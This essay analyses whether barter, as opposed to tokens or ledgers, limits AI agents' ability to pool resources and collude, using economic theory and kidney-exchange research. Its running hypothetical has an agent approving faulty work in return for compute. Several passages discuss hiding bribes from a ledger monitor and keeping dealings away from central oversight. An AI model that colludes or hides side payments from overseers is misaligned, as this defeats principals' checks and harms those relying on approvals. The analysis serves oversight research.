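# Barter between AI agents: does trade without money limit resource pooling and the spread of collusion?

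## What barter between AI agents is, and what is in dispute

Barter between AI agents is the direct exchange of goods, services or favours without money. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling tools, sending messages or making deals, with little or no human approval of each step. In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues picture these agents working for human principals (the people or firms whose goals they serve), using computing resources, and sending and receiving money. But an agent that has no budget, or whose currency other agents won't accept, can still have things they could use, such as idle processors, a dataset, access to a task, or the authority to sign off a piece of work.

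Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents that do research for different organisations to need some way of compensating each other for data, simulators and tools, and they discuss special currencies for AI agents. Without a currency, the agents would have to barter, exchanging goods and services directly. Economists have long regarded barter as clumsy. That clumsiness could limit the harm groups of AI agents do together, since agents that struggle to pay each other may also struggle to pool resources or buy each other's help in breaking rules. Whether it does is an open question, and little research tests it directly.

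### Three agents that cannot swap

Suppose agent A has spare compute (processor time) and wants data. Agent B has data and wants its work approved. Agent C can approve work and wants compute. "Wants" means only that the thing would help the agent's task. In the table, −1 marks what an agent has to spare and +1 what it wants.

| Agent | Compute | Data | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 | +1 | 0 |
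| B | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Every column adds up to zero, so together the agents have exactly as much of everything as they need. But no two of them can make a deal. A needs B's data, but B has no use for compute. B needs C's approval, but C has no use for data. C needs A's compute, but A has no work waiting for approval.

A trade ring solves the problem by having three or more agents each give to the next, so that all get what they want even though no two could swap. In this case, A gives compute to C, C approves B's work, and B sends data to A. But all three must agree to one plan, and whoever gives first has to trust the others to do their part. With a token, a transferable digital unit that the agents accept as payment, they can trade in pairs instead. A pays B one token for the data, B pays the token to C for the approval, and C pays it back to A for the compute. No seller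 has to want anything its buyer produces.

The puzzle is much older than AI. Starr (1972), in *The Structure of Exchange in Barter and Monetary Economies*, used exactly this pattern of three traders and three goods, all at the same price, to pin down what barter cannot do. Starr set three conditions:

- Whoever delivers goods gets goods of equal value back from the same trader.
- Nobody takes a good they don't want or gives up one they don't have to spare.
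- Everyone ends up with all they wanted.

At equilibrium prices (those at which supply matches demand), some set of trades always meets any two of these conditions, but in the three-trader case none meets all three. If the agents insist on equal payment and on taking only what they want, they cannot trade. The ring gives up direct payment, since C receives A's compute and gives A nothing. The token is an exception to the rule about unwanted goods, because agents accept it without having any use for it. Without the ring or the token, B could still accept A's compute, which it has no use for, and trade it to C for the approval, in which case compute would serve the same purpose as the token.

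### The basic terms

A, B and C lack a double coincidence of wants, in which each side holds what the other wants at the same time. The term comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), he described barter as giving what one does not want directly for what one does, and wrote that it takes "a double coincidence, which will rarely happen". His remedy was a medium of exchange, which agents accept because they expect to pass it on, not because they want to use it. Ludwig von Mises made the same distinction in *The Theory of Money and Credit* between direct exchange, where both sides mean to consume what they receive, and indirect exchange, where at least one side means to trade it again.

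Jevons listed two other problems with barter. Without a common measure of value, a hundred goods have 4,950 separate exchange ratios, which must all be consistent with one another. And some goods cannot be divided, so a tailor cannot trade part of a coat for bread. Software can easily track 4,950 ratios, so for AI agents the lack of a double coincidence of wants is probably the more serious obstacle, though indivisibility matters for some goods.

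A ledger is a shared record of who transferred what to whom. Ledgers and tokens can exist without each other, though they are easily confused. A ledger can list favours that were not paid for with tokens, and coins change hands every day without being recorded. A favour is something one agent does for another at some sacrifice to itself, such as approving the other's work or giving it a task, usually in the hope of a return.

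A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate their actions for their members' benefit, and it may be harmless. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents by breaking a rule or at the expense of a principal or third parties. The same transfers can be harmless or collusive. If B's work is sound, the ring of A, B and C harms nobody. If the work is faulty and C approves it anyway to get the compute, the agents are colluding.

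### Exchange, pooling and common ownership

Agents need matching wants only when they have different goals and each expects something in return. Two other arrangements look similar from the outside because they also move compute and data between agents.

Barter differs from resource pooling and from transfers under common ownership. Resource pooling means bringing resources held by several agents under one plan or one holder. If A, B and C are all working towards the same result, A will give C compute simply because the job needs it. Under common ownership, one company runs all three agents, and its scheduling software can move the compute to C whether or not A gets anything in return. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle. *Has the Barter Theory of the Origins of Money Been Rejected?* (Ganev, 2025) quotes a passage from the *Politics* in which members of a household share what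 they have, while separate households barter, wine for corn. *The Theory of Money and Credit* applies the point to money, which has no use inside a single self-sufficient household, or in an economy where a central body distributes everything and forbids individuals to exchange.

An owner may still choose to use a token. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act on a problem, and earn or lose it according to what they contribute. The money is used to manage the agents, not to make up for a missing coincidence of wants, so results from systems like this are little guide to barter between agents with different owners.

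Pooling resources can itself require exchange. Suppose A and B have separate goals and would both gain from putting their resources under one plan, but A would have to contribute more. A may ask for a side payment, a transfer between members of a group that shares out the gains from acting together. Without money, B must then have something A wants, which brings back the problem of the double coincidence of wants. Barter can therefore limit pooling only where someone has to buy the contributions. Copies of one model with the same instructions might not need side payments.

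### Compute, data and approvals as goods

Jevons wrote mostly about things like corn, meat and coats. The goods in the example behave differently from these, and from one another.

An idle hour of compute is lost once the hour has passed, so A cannot wait long for a partner, and B cannot store A's compute until C needs it. Jevons made a similar point about hunters, whose meat spoils too fast to serve as money, while the skins keep. A could avoid this problem by promising an hour at a later date. If other agents accept that promise and pass it on, it has become a token. Compute still has advantages for barter, because it can be divided finely and nearly every agent can use some. Of the three goods, it looks the most likely to become a medium of exchange.

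When B sends A a dataset, B keeps a copy and can offer it to other agents, which gives B more chances of meeting one that has something B wants. Starr's model excludes this, since every unit one trader receives is a unit another has given up. But A can copy the data too, and may undercut B by passing it on. Agreeing on terms is also hard, because A cannot judge the data without seeing it, and has less reason to give anything in return once it has seen the data.

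An approval has value only to the agent whose work needs it. B cannot pass it on, and C cannot trade one to A, so approvals will never work as a medium of exchange. A careful review takes effort, but a false approval takes hardly any, and the main risk to C is that someone finds out. C may therefore lose little by giving a false approval that is worth a great deal to B, which makes approvals the most worrying of the three goods for agents to trade.

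### Credit in place of money

Textbooks usually say that people first bartered, found it inconvenient, and adopted money to solve the problem. The anthropologist David Graeber disagreed. In *On the invention of money* (2011), he argued that the double coincidence of wants is a problem only if people insist on settling every trade on the spot, which neighbours have no reason to do because they can owe each other and settle later. He cited Humphrey (1985), who wrote in *Barter and Economic Disintegration* that "No example of a barter economy, pure and simple, has ever been described". Ganev replies that this counts only against the claim that whole economies ran on barter, and that money could still have grown out of occasional swaps. He adds that Humphrey's article is a study of one people, the Lhomi of Nepal, and that on its second page "never" has softened to "very rare". Chapman, in *Barter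 as a Universal Mode of Exchange*, quotes older anthropologists who had found barter almost everywhere. Fauvelle (2025) argues in *The Trade Theory of Money* that credit serves people who know each other and will meet again, while money arises in trade between strangers. For example, peoples of western North America used shell beads as money before any state existed there. This middle position seems the most useful one here.

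For AI agents, the conditions under which credit works matter more than the history. Humphrey found that delayed barter depends on knowing and trusting one's partner, and even then it could go badly. One trader left three yaks with a distant relative for a business deal and was still waiting for repayment five years later. In Starr's model, trade without direct payment relies on traders' "memories or records", which Starr considered unsatisfactory in a world of "deceit, forgetfulness, and (honest) mistakes in arithmetic". An agent that keeps one identity and remembers past dealings could behave like Graeber's neighbour, but one that starts each task with no memory, or can come back under a new name, is closer to a stranger. A shared ledger could supply the missing memory, which might give agents much of the benefit of money without their using it.

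### The three claims

The pooling claim is that the need for a double coincidence keeps agents from combining their resources and splits coalitions into smaller groups. It would gain support if agents limited to swaps left many useful trades undone, if the shortfall grew with group size, and if adding a token removed it with nothing else changed. In a simple trial by Imas and Krishnan, for instance, barter worked less well as the number of agents rose. The claim would lose support if agents found rings easily or managed on credit. There is some reason to expect this. Even in the 1870s, as Jevons noted, a London newspaper called *The Exchange and Mart* matched people who wanted to swap, such as the owner of a bicycle and some old coins who wanted a good concertina. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that AI is making it far easier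 to find partners, negotiate with them and enforce agreements. If so, A, B and C could spot their ring almost at once, though they would still have to trust each other to complete it.

According to the spread claim, barter also slows the spread of collusion. Say B's work is faulty and B wants C to pass it. B has only data, which C doesn't want, so B cannot bribe C without bringing in A. With a token, B could pay C directly without A knowing. Involving A is inconvenient for B and adds a possible witness, but it also makes the colluding group bigger, so barter might make collusion rarer but larger. The claim could be tested by checking whether groups that cannot make side payments form less often, break up sooner or recruit fewer members than similar groups that can. Records of human cartels bear on this, but applying their lessons to AI agents is an inference. Collusion that needs no payment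 would count most heavily against the claim. Two sellers that both keep their prices high each profit directly, and an agent can copy another's cheating without giving it anything in return. If most collusion among AI agents is like this, whether they have money makes little difference to its spread.

Finally, the monitoring claim holds that a shared token or ledger would make collusion easier to detect. A payment from B to C just before C approves B's work would stand out in a ledger, whereas a dataset sent today in return for a favour next week looks like ordinary cooperation. A fair test would give one monitor the same agents with and without the record, and count both the collusion it catches and the innocent deals it flags by mistake. The claim fails if agents settle their debts outside the ledger, or if B can hide the bribe by overpaying C for a trivial service. A higher detection rate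 wouldn't settle the matter, because if the spread claim is right, a token also makes collusion easier to arrange. The deciding measure is how much collusion remains undetected. A ledger without a token would avoid some of this difficulty but probably not all of it, since a reliable record of who owes whom would give agents what they need to trade on credit.

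## Economic theory: how much trade direct swaps leave undone

No two of A, B and C can swap directly, because their wants run in a circle. Few real groups will fit this pattern exactly, so it helps to calculate how many swaps are possible when wants are random.

### Wants that fall at random

Suppose each of n agents holds one good and wants one other, and exactly one agent wants each good. Giving each good to the agent who wants it would satisfy all n agents. How many pairs could swap directly?

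Take n = 8. There are 14,833 patterns of wants in which no agent wants its own good, and suppose all of them are equally likely. There are 28 ways to pick two agents out of eight. If those two want each other's goods, the other six must want goods from among themselves, which can happen in 265 ways. The expected number of pairs that can swap is therefore

28 × 265 / 14,833 ≈ 0.50

On average, one of the eight agents gets what it wants by swapping directly. In 8,988 of the patterns, or 61%, no pair can swap.

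Adding agents doesn't raise the expected number of matching pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, but the chance that a given pair matches shrinks just as fast.

| Agents | Expected pairs that can swap | Share of agents served |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.1% |

If the goods have equal value and everyone accepts a token, all the agents can be served at any group size.

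This is close to the worst case for barter, since each agent has a use for only one thing. Suppose each could use k of the other agents' goods, again at random. An agent can then expect to find about k²/n partners for a direct swap. In a group of 1,000, an agent that can use ten of the others' goods can expect about 0.1 partners, and each agent would need to be able to use about 32 goods to expect one partner. But if each agent can use a fixed share of the goods on offer, say a tenth, barter works better in bigger groups. The expected number of partners is then about 1 among 100 agents and 10 among 1,000.

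The claim that the pooling shortfall grows with the size of the group depends on what newcomers bring. Direct swaps serve a shrinking share of the group if newcomers mostly bring new kinds of goods, such as specialised datasets, but swaps get easier if they bring more of what others already want, such as compute.

### Chance meetings, with and without money

The best-known formal treatment of the double coincidence of wants is a search model by Kiyotaki and Wright. Economists usually start from the version in *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (1993), which simplifies one from 1989. Each agent makes one kind of good, never wants its own, and meets other agents in pairs at random. In each meeting, each agent wants the other's good with probability x. If the two wants are independent, barter succeeds in a fraction x² of meetings.

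Suppose the chance that one agent wants another's good is x = 0.1. Barter requires both agents to want what the other has, which happens in one meeting in 100, so an agent waits 100 meetings on average. With money, an agent needs ten meetings on average to find a buyer and about ten more to find a seller with something it wants, for a total of about 20. In general, the average wait is 1/x² meetings with barter and 2/x with money, so money is faster whenever x is below one half.

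The comparison flatters money, because it assumes that every buyer can pay and every seller has something left to sell. In the model, only a share M of the agents hold money, one unit each, and they cannot produce anything until they have spent it. If M is one half, the sale takes 20 meetings and the purchase another 20. An agent that also takes any direct swap it comes across on the way gets the total down to about 36, which is still far better than 100. The advantage grows as wants get narrower. With 100 goods and half the agents holding money, the formula in the University of Helsinki's *Monetary theory* (2015), a set of lecture notes, gives a trade in about one meeting in 200, against one in 10,000 under pure barter. (Each money trade is only half of what an agent needs, so the true gain is smaller than the ratio suggests.)

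Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, a primer on these models, list the other simplifications:

- Agents live forever, and every good comes in whole units.
- Nobody can store goods, so no good can itself become money.
- Nobody knows what a partner did in earlier meetings, and nobody can enforce a long-term promise.

The assumption that agents don't know their partners' records matters most here, because agents with known records could trade on credit instead. The ban on storage matters less. Kiyotaki and Wright's 1989 version allowed storage, and some goods became money. Agents sometimes accepted a good that was harder to store because it was easier to trade away.

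In the 1993 model there is always an equilibrium in which nobody accepts money, since nobody wants to be left holding it. Rupert and colleagues also work out when an equilibrium exists in which everybody accepts it. For a token with no use of its own, the condition is

rc ≤ αx(1 − M)(1 − y)(u − c)

Here u is the value of consuming a good, c is the cost of making one, α is the number of meetings per period, r is the rate at which agents discount the future, and y is the chance that a partner who has what you want also wants what you have. Tokens therefore circulate more easily when agents are patient, tokens are not too plentiful, and barter rarely works. Impatience could be an obstacle for AI agents, because one that will shut down at the end of its task has little reason to work for a token it can spend only later, unless its owner keeps the balance.

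In one variant in the primer, agents that hold money can still produce, which seems closer to how software would behave. Money is harder to establish in that case, because an agent that can barter while holding money is less eager to spend it.

### When trading in pairs is enough

Search models measure how long trades take. Other models let agents meet as often as they like and are used to study the final allocation. An allocation is pairwise optimal if no two traders can rearrange what they hold so that one gains and neither loses. It is Pareto optimal if no group of any size can do so. When an allocation is pairwise optimal but not Pareto optimal, some gains from trade remain that swaps between two agents can never achieve.

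Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give an example with three traders, each holding one unit of two goods.

| Trader | Holds | Value per unit of good 1 | Value per unit of good 2 | Value per unit of good 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Goods 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Goods 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Goods 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Trader 1 wants to trade some of good 2 for more of good 1, but only trader 3 has good 1 to offer, and trader 3 has no use for good 2. The other two traders face the same problem. All three can gain if trader 1 gives a little of good 2 to trader 2, trader 2 gives the same amount of good 3 to trader 3, and trader 3 gives the same amount of good 1 to trader 1. Each trader then gives up something it values at 1 per unit and gets something it values at 2.

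Suppose all three traders also hold a fourth good, which each values at 1 per unit. Trader 1 can then offer trader 3 one and a half units of it for each unit of good 1. Both gain, because a unit of good 1 is worth 2 to trader 1 and only 1 to trader 3. The other two pairs can make matching deals. The payments cancel out, so swaps between pairs achieve the result that had required all three to trade at once.

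Feldman (1973) proved the general result in *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*. If there is a good that every trader holds and values, then an allocation that no pair can improve is one that no larger group can improve either. Suppose that good is compute, and two traders who also hold data would exchange data for compute at different rates. Both could gain by trading, so once no pair can improve, their rates must be equal. A trader with compute but no data must value data at no more than that rate, or it would buy some. The same holds for every other good, so each has a single price in compute. Because these prices are consistent with every trader's valuations, no larger group can improve the allocation.

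A token has no value of its own, so it meets the condition only as long as the agents expect others to accept it. The condition also fails if an agent runs out of the common good. Goldman and Starr show that this requirement loosens when larger groups can trade. If any three agents can make a deal together, one agent may lack the common good, and if any four can, two may, which is still very few in a population of hundreds.

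Goldman and Starr credit Trout Rader with the mirror image of Feldman's result. Trading in pairs is enough if one trader holds some of every good, because that trader can act as middleman for all the others. This suggests that one well-stocked AI agent or platform could take the place of a token, though it would also concentrate a lot of resources in one place.

Axtell's *The Complexity of Exchange* is more optimistic about swaps, and describes repeated pairwise trade across a large population as converging to Pareto-optimal allocations. That cannot be true for every set of holdings, since Goldman and Starr's three traders cannot make even a first swap. It is plausible where holdings overlap a good deal, but much less so among specialists that each hold one or two things.

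Feldman's result is probably the biggest theoretical problem for the pooling claim. Compute is close to being a good that every AI agent holds and values. If it is one, agents could achieve through swaps everything they could achieve with money, including bribery. "No group can do better" counts only the agents' own gains, so a deal in which B gives C compute to pass faulty work counts as an improvement, however much it harms their principals. The lack of money would still limit agents that have no compute they are free to give away, and whether agents have any is largely up to the people who run them.

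Each trader in these models values its own holdings separately, so holdings are never worth more because two agents have combined them. The results therefore apply to trades between agents but have little bearing on joint projects, where agents must split a gain that none of them could have made alone.

### Which exchange system is simplest?

In *Money as minimal complexity*, Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2018) make a case for money that doesn't depend on traders' preferences. They define a system for exchanging m goods as a list of which goods traders may offer for which others, and consider every system that meets basic conditions of fairness and convenience. For instance, a system must treat all traders alike, and no trader may come away with strictly less than they put in.

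They then measure two kinds of complexity. Time complexity is the number of steps it takes to turn one good into another, for the worst pair of goods. Price complexity is the number of figures a trader must know to work out the exchange rate, again for the worst pair. Each figure is the total amount of one good on offer for another.

With more than three goods, exactly three systems are minimally complex, meaning that no other system does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

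| System | Permitted exchanges | Steps | Figures | With 100 goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | Each good for money, and money for each good | 2 | 4 | 2 steps, 4 figures |
| Cycle | Good 1 for good 2, good 2 for good 3, and so on round to good 1 | m − 1 | 2 | 99 steps, 2 figures |
| Complete graph | Any good for any other | 1 | m(m − 1) | 1 step, 9,900 figures |

In the star, a trader sells one good for money and buys another. The exchange rate between the two depends on only four figures, however many goods there are: the amount of each of the two goods offered for money, and the amount of money offered for each. As the number of goods grows, the cycle needs more steps and the complete graph needs more figures. Only the star limits both steps and figures. The 9,900 figures are Jevons's 4,950 exchange ratios counted once in each direction.

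The number of goods needed for the star to be the least complex arrangement depends on how much traders mind each kind of complexity. If each kind gets at least a tenth of the total weight, Dubey and colleagues calculate that 22 goods are enough. Software can read figures with very little effort, so the weights for AI agents could be much more lopsided. But even if one extra step counted as much as learning a million figures, the star would be the least complex from 1,001 goods upwards, by their formula. The complete graph is the least complex at every size only if traders give no weight to the information they need. The argument for the star is weaker for AI agents than for people, but it still has some force in a market with thousands of goods.

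The complete graph is less like barter than it first appears, because agents don't swap in pairs. Everyone hands their offers to a central system, which works out what each trader gets back, so no one has to find a partner with matching wants. Dubey and colleagues contrast it with a system that has a separate trading post for each pair of goods. That system is closer to real barter, and the exchange rates at its different posts are almost never consistent. They also point out that a system could settle only each trader's net balance, so that a chain of exchanges takes a single step, but somebody would have to keep the books. In these systems, agents that want quick exchange at consistent prices without money need a central body that sees every offer, which a group trying to hide its dealings would presumably want to avoid.

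### Does fast search solve the problem?

One objection is Obadia's point that AI makes trading partners much easier to find. If the trouble with barter is that it takes 100 meetings instead of 20, the extra meetings make little difference for a program that can contact 100 others in a second.

The reply treats the cost of finding a partner and the absence of one as the same problem. In the notation of Rupert and colleagues, the number of direct swaps open to an agent in each period depends on the product of α, x and y. Faster search raises α, the number of meetings, but does not change y, the chance that a partner with the right good wants something in return. When three or more types of agent each want what the next type makes, as with A, B and C, y is zero. They could meet a million times a second and never make a swap. In the random pattern of eight agents, those using a perfect directory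 would learn immediately that no swap was available 61% of the time.

Economists have checked whether the case for money depends on agents meeting by chance. In *Directed Matching and Monetary Exchange*, Corbae, Temzelides and Wright (2003) let agents choose whom to meet. Some results changed significantly, but the model could still include the double-coincidence problem, and Rupert and colleagues say the basic insights carry over. In their view, what matters is that agents trade in pairs. In Schröder's model in *Reconsidering Money* (2001), the absence of a double coincidence is reason enough to use money, even without search costs. Actual markets probably fall somewhere between random and deliberate meetings. *Endogenous Matching and Money with Random Consumption Preferences* combines deliberate meetings with wants that vary at random, on the grounds that people usually know whom they are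 dealing with but not always what they will want.

Search does help when partners exist but are hard to find. If each agent can use a tenth of the goods on offer, the chance that a given agent has at least one direct partner is about 9% in a group of ten, 63% in a group of 100, and nearly 100% in a group of 1,000. Software could easily check 1,000 offers for every trade, which people would struggle to do. So Obadia's point holds for widely useful goods in large groups, but it is much weaker for something like approval of a particular piece of work, which perhaps only one or two agents have the authority to give.

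Faster search also makes money work better. A higher α makes it easier to meet the condition for a token to circulate, and it shortens the wait for a sale by the same proportion as the wait for a swap. In the simple comparison, when x = 0.1, trade with money is five times faster than barter at any speed of search.

Searching for trading partners also requires more information, even among agents that already use money. Guthmann and Albrecht (2020), in *On the Informational Efficiency of Markets*, compare a market where everyone sees one price with one where buyers and sellers search and bargain. With k types of buyer and k types of seller, bargaining can involve k² prices, so 1,000 types on each side can mean a million prices instead of one. If a market-maker posts a buying price and a selling price for everybody, only two prices are needed. In a later version, *Market Microstructure and Informational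 Complexity*, Guthmann and Albrecht (2025) conclude that this favours organised markets if agents can handle only so much complexity. A computer can easily store a million prices, though negotiating each of them might not be easy. The buyers in this model already have something all the sellers accept, so the result is about search, and barter would add the problem of matching wants.

Even after a successful search, a swap may not capture all the gains from trade. *The Role of Money in Double Coincidence Environments* studies meetings in which each side wants what the other makes, but one wants it more. The two produce and exchange inefficient amounts without money, but efficient amounts with it, provided their tastes are not too far apart. Suppose A badly needs B's data, but B has little use for A's compute. A could make up the difference in tokens. Without tokens, B may hand over only part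 of the data, or A may have to give up far more compute than B can use well.

A better search would look for larger groups instead of pairs. In the example with random wants, every pattern of wants divides the eight agents into rings of two or more, so a program that could read everyone's wants could serve all eight, provided they kept their promises.

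## Economic theory: rings, chains and credit in place of money

Rings can serve everyone in the random-wants example, and software can find them quickly. The standard method, top trading cycles, dates from work by Shapley and Scarf in 1974. Every agent points to the holder of the good it wants most. Since everyone points to someone, a trail of pointers eventually returns to an agent it has already passed, which closes a ring. The agents in the ring trade and leave, and the others point again until nobody is left. A points to B, B to C and C to A, so they need only one round. The result lies in what economists call the core, as Anderson, Ashlagi and colleagues (2017) note in *Efficient Dynamic Barter Exchange*. No subgroup could do better by trading only among its own members, so a coalition that shares out its goods this way has no reason to split over them.

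Getting every member to deliver is harder. Among 1,000 agents with random wants, the average agent belongs to a ring of about 500. If each member has a 1% chance of failing to deliver, a ring of three succeeds 97% of the time, and a ring of 500 succeeds less than 1% of the time. The group could rule out rings longer than three, but then only about two of the 1,000 agents could trade.

A limit on length also makes the best set of rings harder to compute. Fast algorithms exist for pairs alone and for rings of any length. For rings of up to three, *Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints* (2016) classes the problem as APX-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can always get as close to the best answer as one likes, unless P = NP. This matters little in practice, because the paper's limit for the number of agents served is a ratio of 698 to 697, which doesn't rule out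 a fast algorithm that always comes within 0.2% of the best answer.

Agents might also lie about what they want. *Barter Exchange with Bounded Trading Cycles* (2024) reports that when each agent can trade several items, a fast method finds the best outcome and gives nobody a reason to lie, but only if rings can be of any length. When trades are limited to pairs, the paper's method guarantees only an eighth of the best result.

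So AI agents can probably handle the computation that rings require, and the main difficulty is enforcement. They could hand their goods to a program that releases everything at once. This would work for a dataset or a signed approval, but A delivers its compute over hours and could stop halfway. Agents whose deal breaks their principals' rules also can't take a defaulter to court.

### Kidney exchange

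The best-studied market without money is kidney exchange. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor, often a relative, whose kidney is not a match. Almost every country bans payment for organs, so these patients swap donors. Clearinghouses started with swaps between two patient-donor pairs and later added some three-way rings, but they keep rings short because the operations are hard to arrange. Anderson and colleagues report that by 2017 most of the transplants came from chains.

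A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger. The recipient's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on, so every pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If a donor backs out, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. In a ring carried out one step at a time, the pair that gives first could end up with no kidney and no donor for another exchange.

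An AI agent that finishes its task with compute to spare could start a chain too, since the compute would otherwise go to waste. Suppose agent D gives its spare compute to C. C then approves B's work, B sends its data to A, and A now has compute to pass on to the next agent. A, B and C don't have to go first, but once each has what it wanted, the chain gives it no reason to pass anything on. An agent might keep its word because of its training or instructions, or because others would remember if it didn't.

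### How long agents wait

In Anderson and colleagues' model, one agent arrives in each period with one item. Each agent's item suits any other agent with probability p, independently of everything else. Agents leave once they have traded. The table shows the average wait when the clearinghouse makes every exchange as soon as it becomes possible.

| Permitted exchanges | Wait grows as | Average wait at p = 0.01 |
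| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 1/p² | About 6,931 periods |
| Pairs and rings of three | 1/p^1.5 | About 637 periods |
| A single continuing chain | 1/p | 100 periods times an unknown constant |

The figure for pairs is simple to derive. Each swap removes two agents, and only one arrives per period, so in the long run half of all arrivals must find a partner on arrival. Two agents suit each other with probability p². If n agents are waiting, a new arrival finds no partner with probability (1 − p²)ⁿ, and setting this equal to one half gives n ≈ ln 2 / p². With one arrival per period, the average wait in periods equals the average number of agents waiting.

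With rings of three, one arrival in three must complete a ring. There are about n² ways to choose the other two members in order, and each works with probability p³, so n ≈ √ln(3/2) / p^1.5. Anderson and colleagues prove that the wait grows at this rate, but the constant is a conjecture, and so is the figure of 637 that depends on it. The formula fits their simulations fairly well. At p = 0.04 it gives 80 periods, and the simulated average was 85, compared with 435 for pairs alone.

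Each increase in the maximum ring length would shorten the wait by less. Anderson and colleagues conjecture that with rings of up to k agents the wait grows as 1/p^(k/(k−1)). Ignoring constants, at p = 0.01 the wait is 10,000 for pairs, 1,000 for rings of up to three, 464 for up to four and 316 for up to five, and it never falls below 100. Chains reach the 1/p rate without the need to coordinate a long ring, but in the simulations their advantage over rings of three was smaller than the formulas suggest, possibly because a chain stalls until someone arrives who wants the last agent's item.

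No method of exchange in the model beats the 1/p rate, because an agent has to wait about that long for one suitable item to turn up. A token wouldn't make suitable items turn up any sooner, so it probably couldn't do much better than a chain unless the group also kept a stock of unsold goods.

Several assumptions matter for AI agents:

- Agents will wait as long as it takes, and their items keep.
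- They don't mind which suitable item they get.
- A central planner sees every want and arranges every exchange.
- Nobody breaks a promise.

Software can shorten each period. If a new agent arrived every second, 6,931 periods would take just under two hours and 637 would take under 11 minutes. If the good is idle compute, the length of the wait could determine whether it still exists when a partner arrives.

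In this model, the clearinghouse gains almost nothing by making agents wait until more arrive, but that changes when some agents are much easier to match than others. *Kidney Exchange in Dynamic Sparse Heterogenous Pools* (Ashlagi, Jaillet and Manshadi, 2013) found that making easy-to-match pairs wait a while can produce many more matches. Among AI agents, those offering compute would presumably be the easiest to match. A planner could ask them to wait, but without a planner they would have little reason to wait for a partner that needs their help more.

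### Sequences of deals between software agents

A kidney patient needs one kidney. AI agents will often want combinations, such as a dataset together with the compute to process it, and pooling is most useful when things are worth more together. Computer scientists were studying this case for software agents in the 1990s. Tuomas Sandholm looked at agents that pay each other to take over tasks, and in 1998 distinguished four simple types of contract:

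- One agent passes a single task to another.
- One agent passes a bundle of tasks to another.
- Two agents swap one task each.
- Several agents trade at once, each passing at most one task to each of the others.

Each of the four contract types can improve some arrangements that the other three cannot. Even with all four available, a group can reach an arrangement that is not the best possible but that no permitted contract improves. Only contracts that combine all four features, and so can move any number of tasks among any number of agents, are sure to reach the best arrangement, though this can take an impractical number of steps in large groups.

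*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) extended this work to indivisible resources and to agents without money. If agents can make side payments, any sequence of deals that benefit everyone involved ends at the allocation with the highest total value. Every such deal raises the total, and the number of allocations is finite, so the deals must eventually end. They can't end at a lower total, because the winners from moving directly to a better allocation would gain enough to compensate the losers, making that deal acceptable to everyone.

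Without side payments, the deals are guaranteed to reach only a Pareto optimal allocation, whose total value can be much lower than the maximum. In one of their examples, agent 1 holds a resource worth 5 to it, and agent 2 holds one worth 2 to it. Agent 2 would value the two together at 17, so pooling them would raise the total from 7 to 17. With money, agent 2 could pay anything between 5 and 15 for agent 1's resource, and both would gain. Without money, agent 1 refuses to trade, because agent 2's resource is worth only 3 to it. The example illustrates the claim that barter limits pooling, but it depends on agent 2 having nothing else that agent 1 values. If agent 2 had enough spare compute, it could offer that instead of money.

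Money does not remove the need for deals among many agents. Suppose each of five agents needs an exact set of tools. Four have a working set and one doesn't, and only one rearrangement, involving all five, would give everyone a working set. Any partial rearrangement leaves at least one agent without a working set, so it can't raise the total value, and no payment can make it worthwhile for everybody. Endriss and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every deal that agents can't split into separate deals between separate groups, with or without money. So when goods are worth much more in combination, agents that can pay each other in tokens may still need to get a large group to agree at once.

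Agents with simpler preferences can manage with simpler deals. If a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, agents with money can reach the highest total value by selling one item at a time. If each item is either useful or worthless to an agent, the agents don't need money, as long as they give away what they have no use for. A then gives its compute to C, C approves B's work, and B sends its data to A, as three separate gifts.

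AI agents might make such gifts. An agent trained to be helpful could well give idle compute to another that asks, unless its instructions forbid it. This is an inference, and it doesn't extend to every favour. If C risks trouble by approving faulty work, it must be willing to take that risk, not just to give away things it doesn't need.

All these results assume that agents spot every deal that would benefit them and agree on terms. Agents may hide how much they want something to get a better price, and Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that this can block good deals. AI agents also miss deals. In a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents built on language models achieved 62% of the possible surplus and people achieved 59%. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so current agents may well do better.

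### A record of favours instead of money

In *Money is Memory*, Kocherlakota (1996) compared groups that have money with groups that have only memory, in settings where nobody can commit to future actions. Money here is an object in fixed supply that nobody consumes or uses in production. Memory means that each agent knows the full history of everyone it has dealt with, directly or through others. Kocherlakota proved that a group with memory can achieve any allocation it could achieve with money. The reverse isn't always true, so money is in effect a primitive form of memory.

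In the proof, agents imitate money by keeping imaginary balances. Giving raises an agent's balance and receiving lowers it, and agents give only to those whose balance is positive. Suppose A starts with a balance of one. B sends A the data, which moves the credit to B. C then approves B's work because B's balance is positive, and A later gives C compute for the same reason. No agent gets help back from the one it helped, and no token changes hands. If an agent refuses when it should give, the others can see this and stop helping it.

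A group with a trusted record of favours is therefore no longer confined to barter. If agents can keep such a record, withholding a currency from them does little to limit resource pooling or the spread of collusion. Agents with shared storage could keep one easily, though their overseers might be able to read it.

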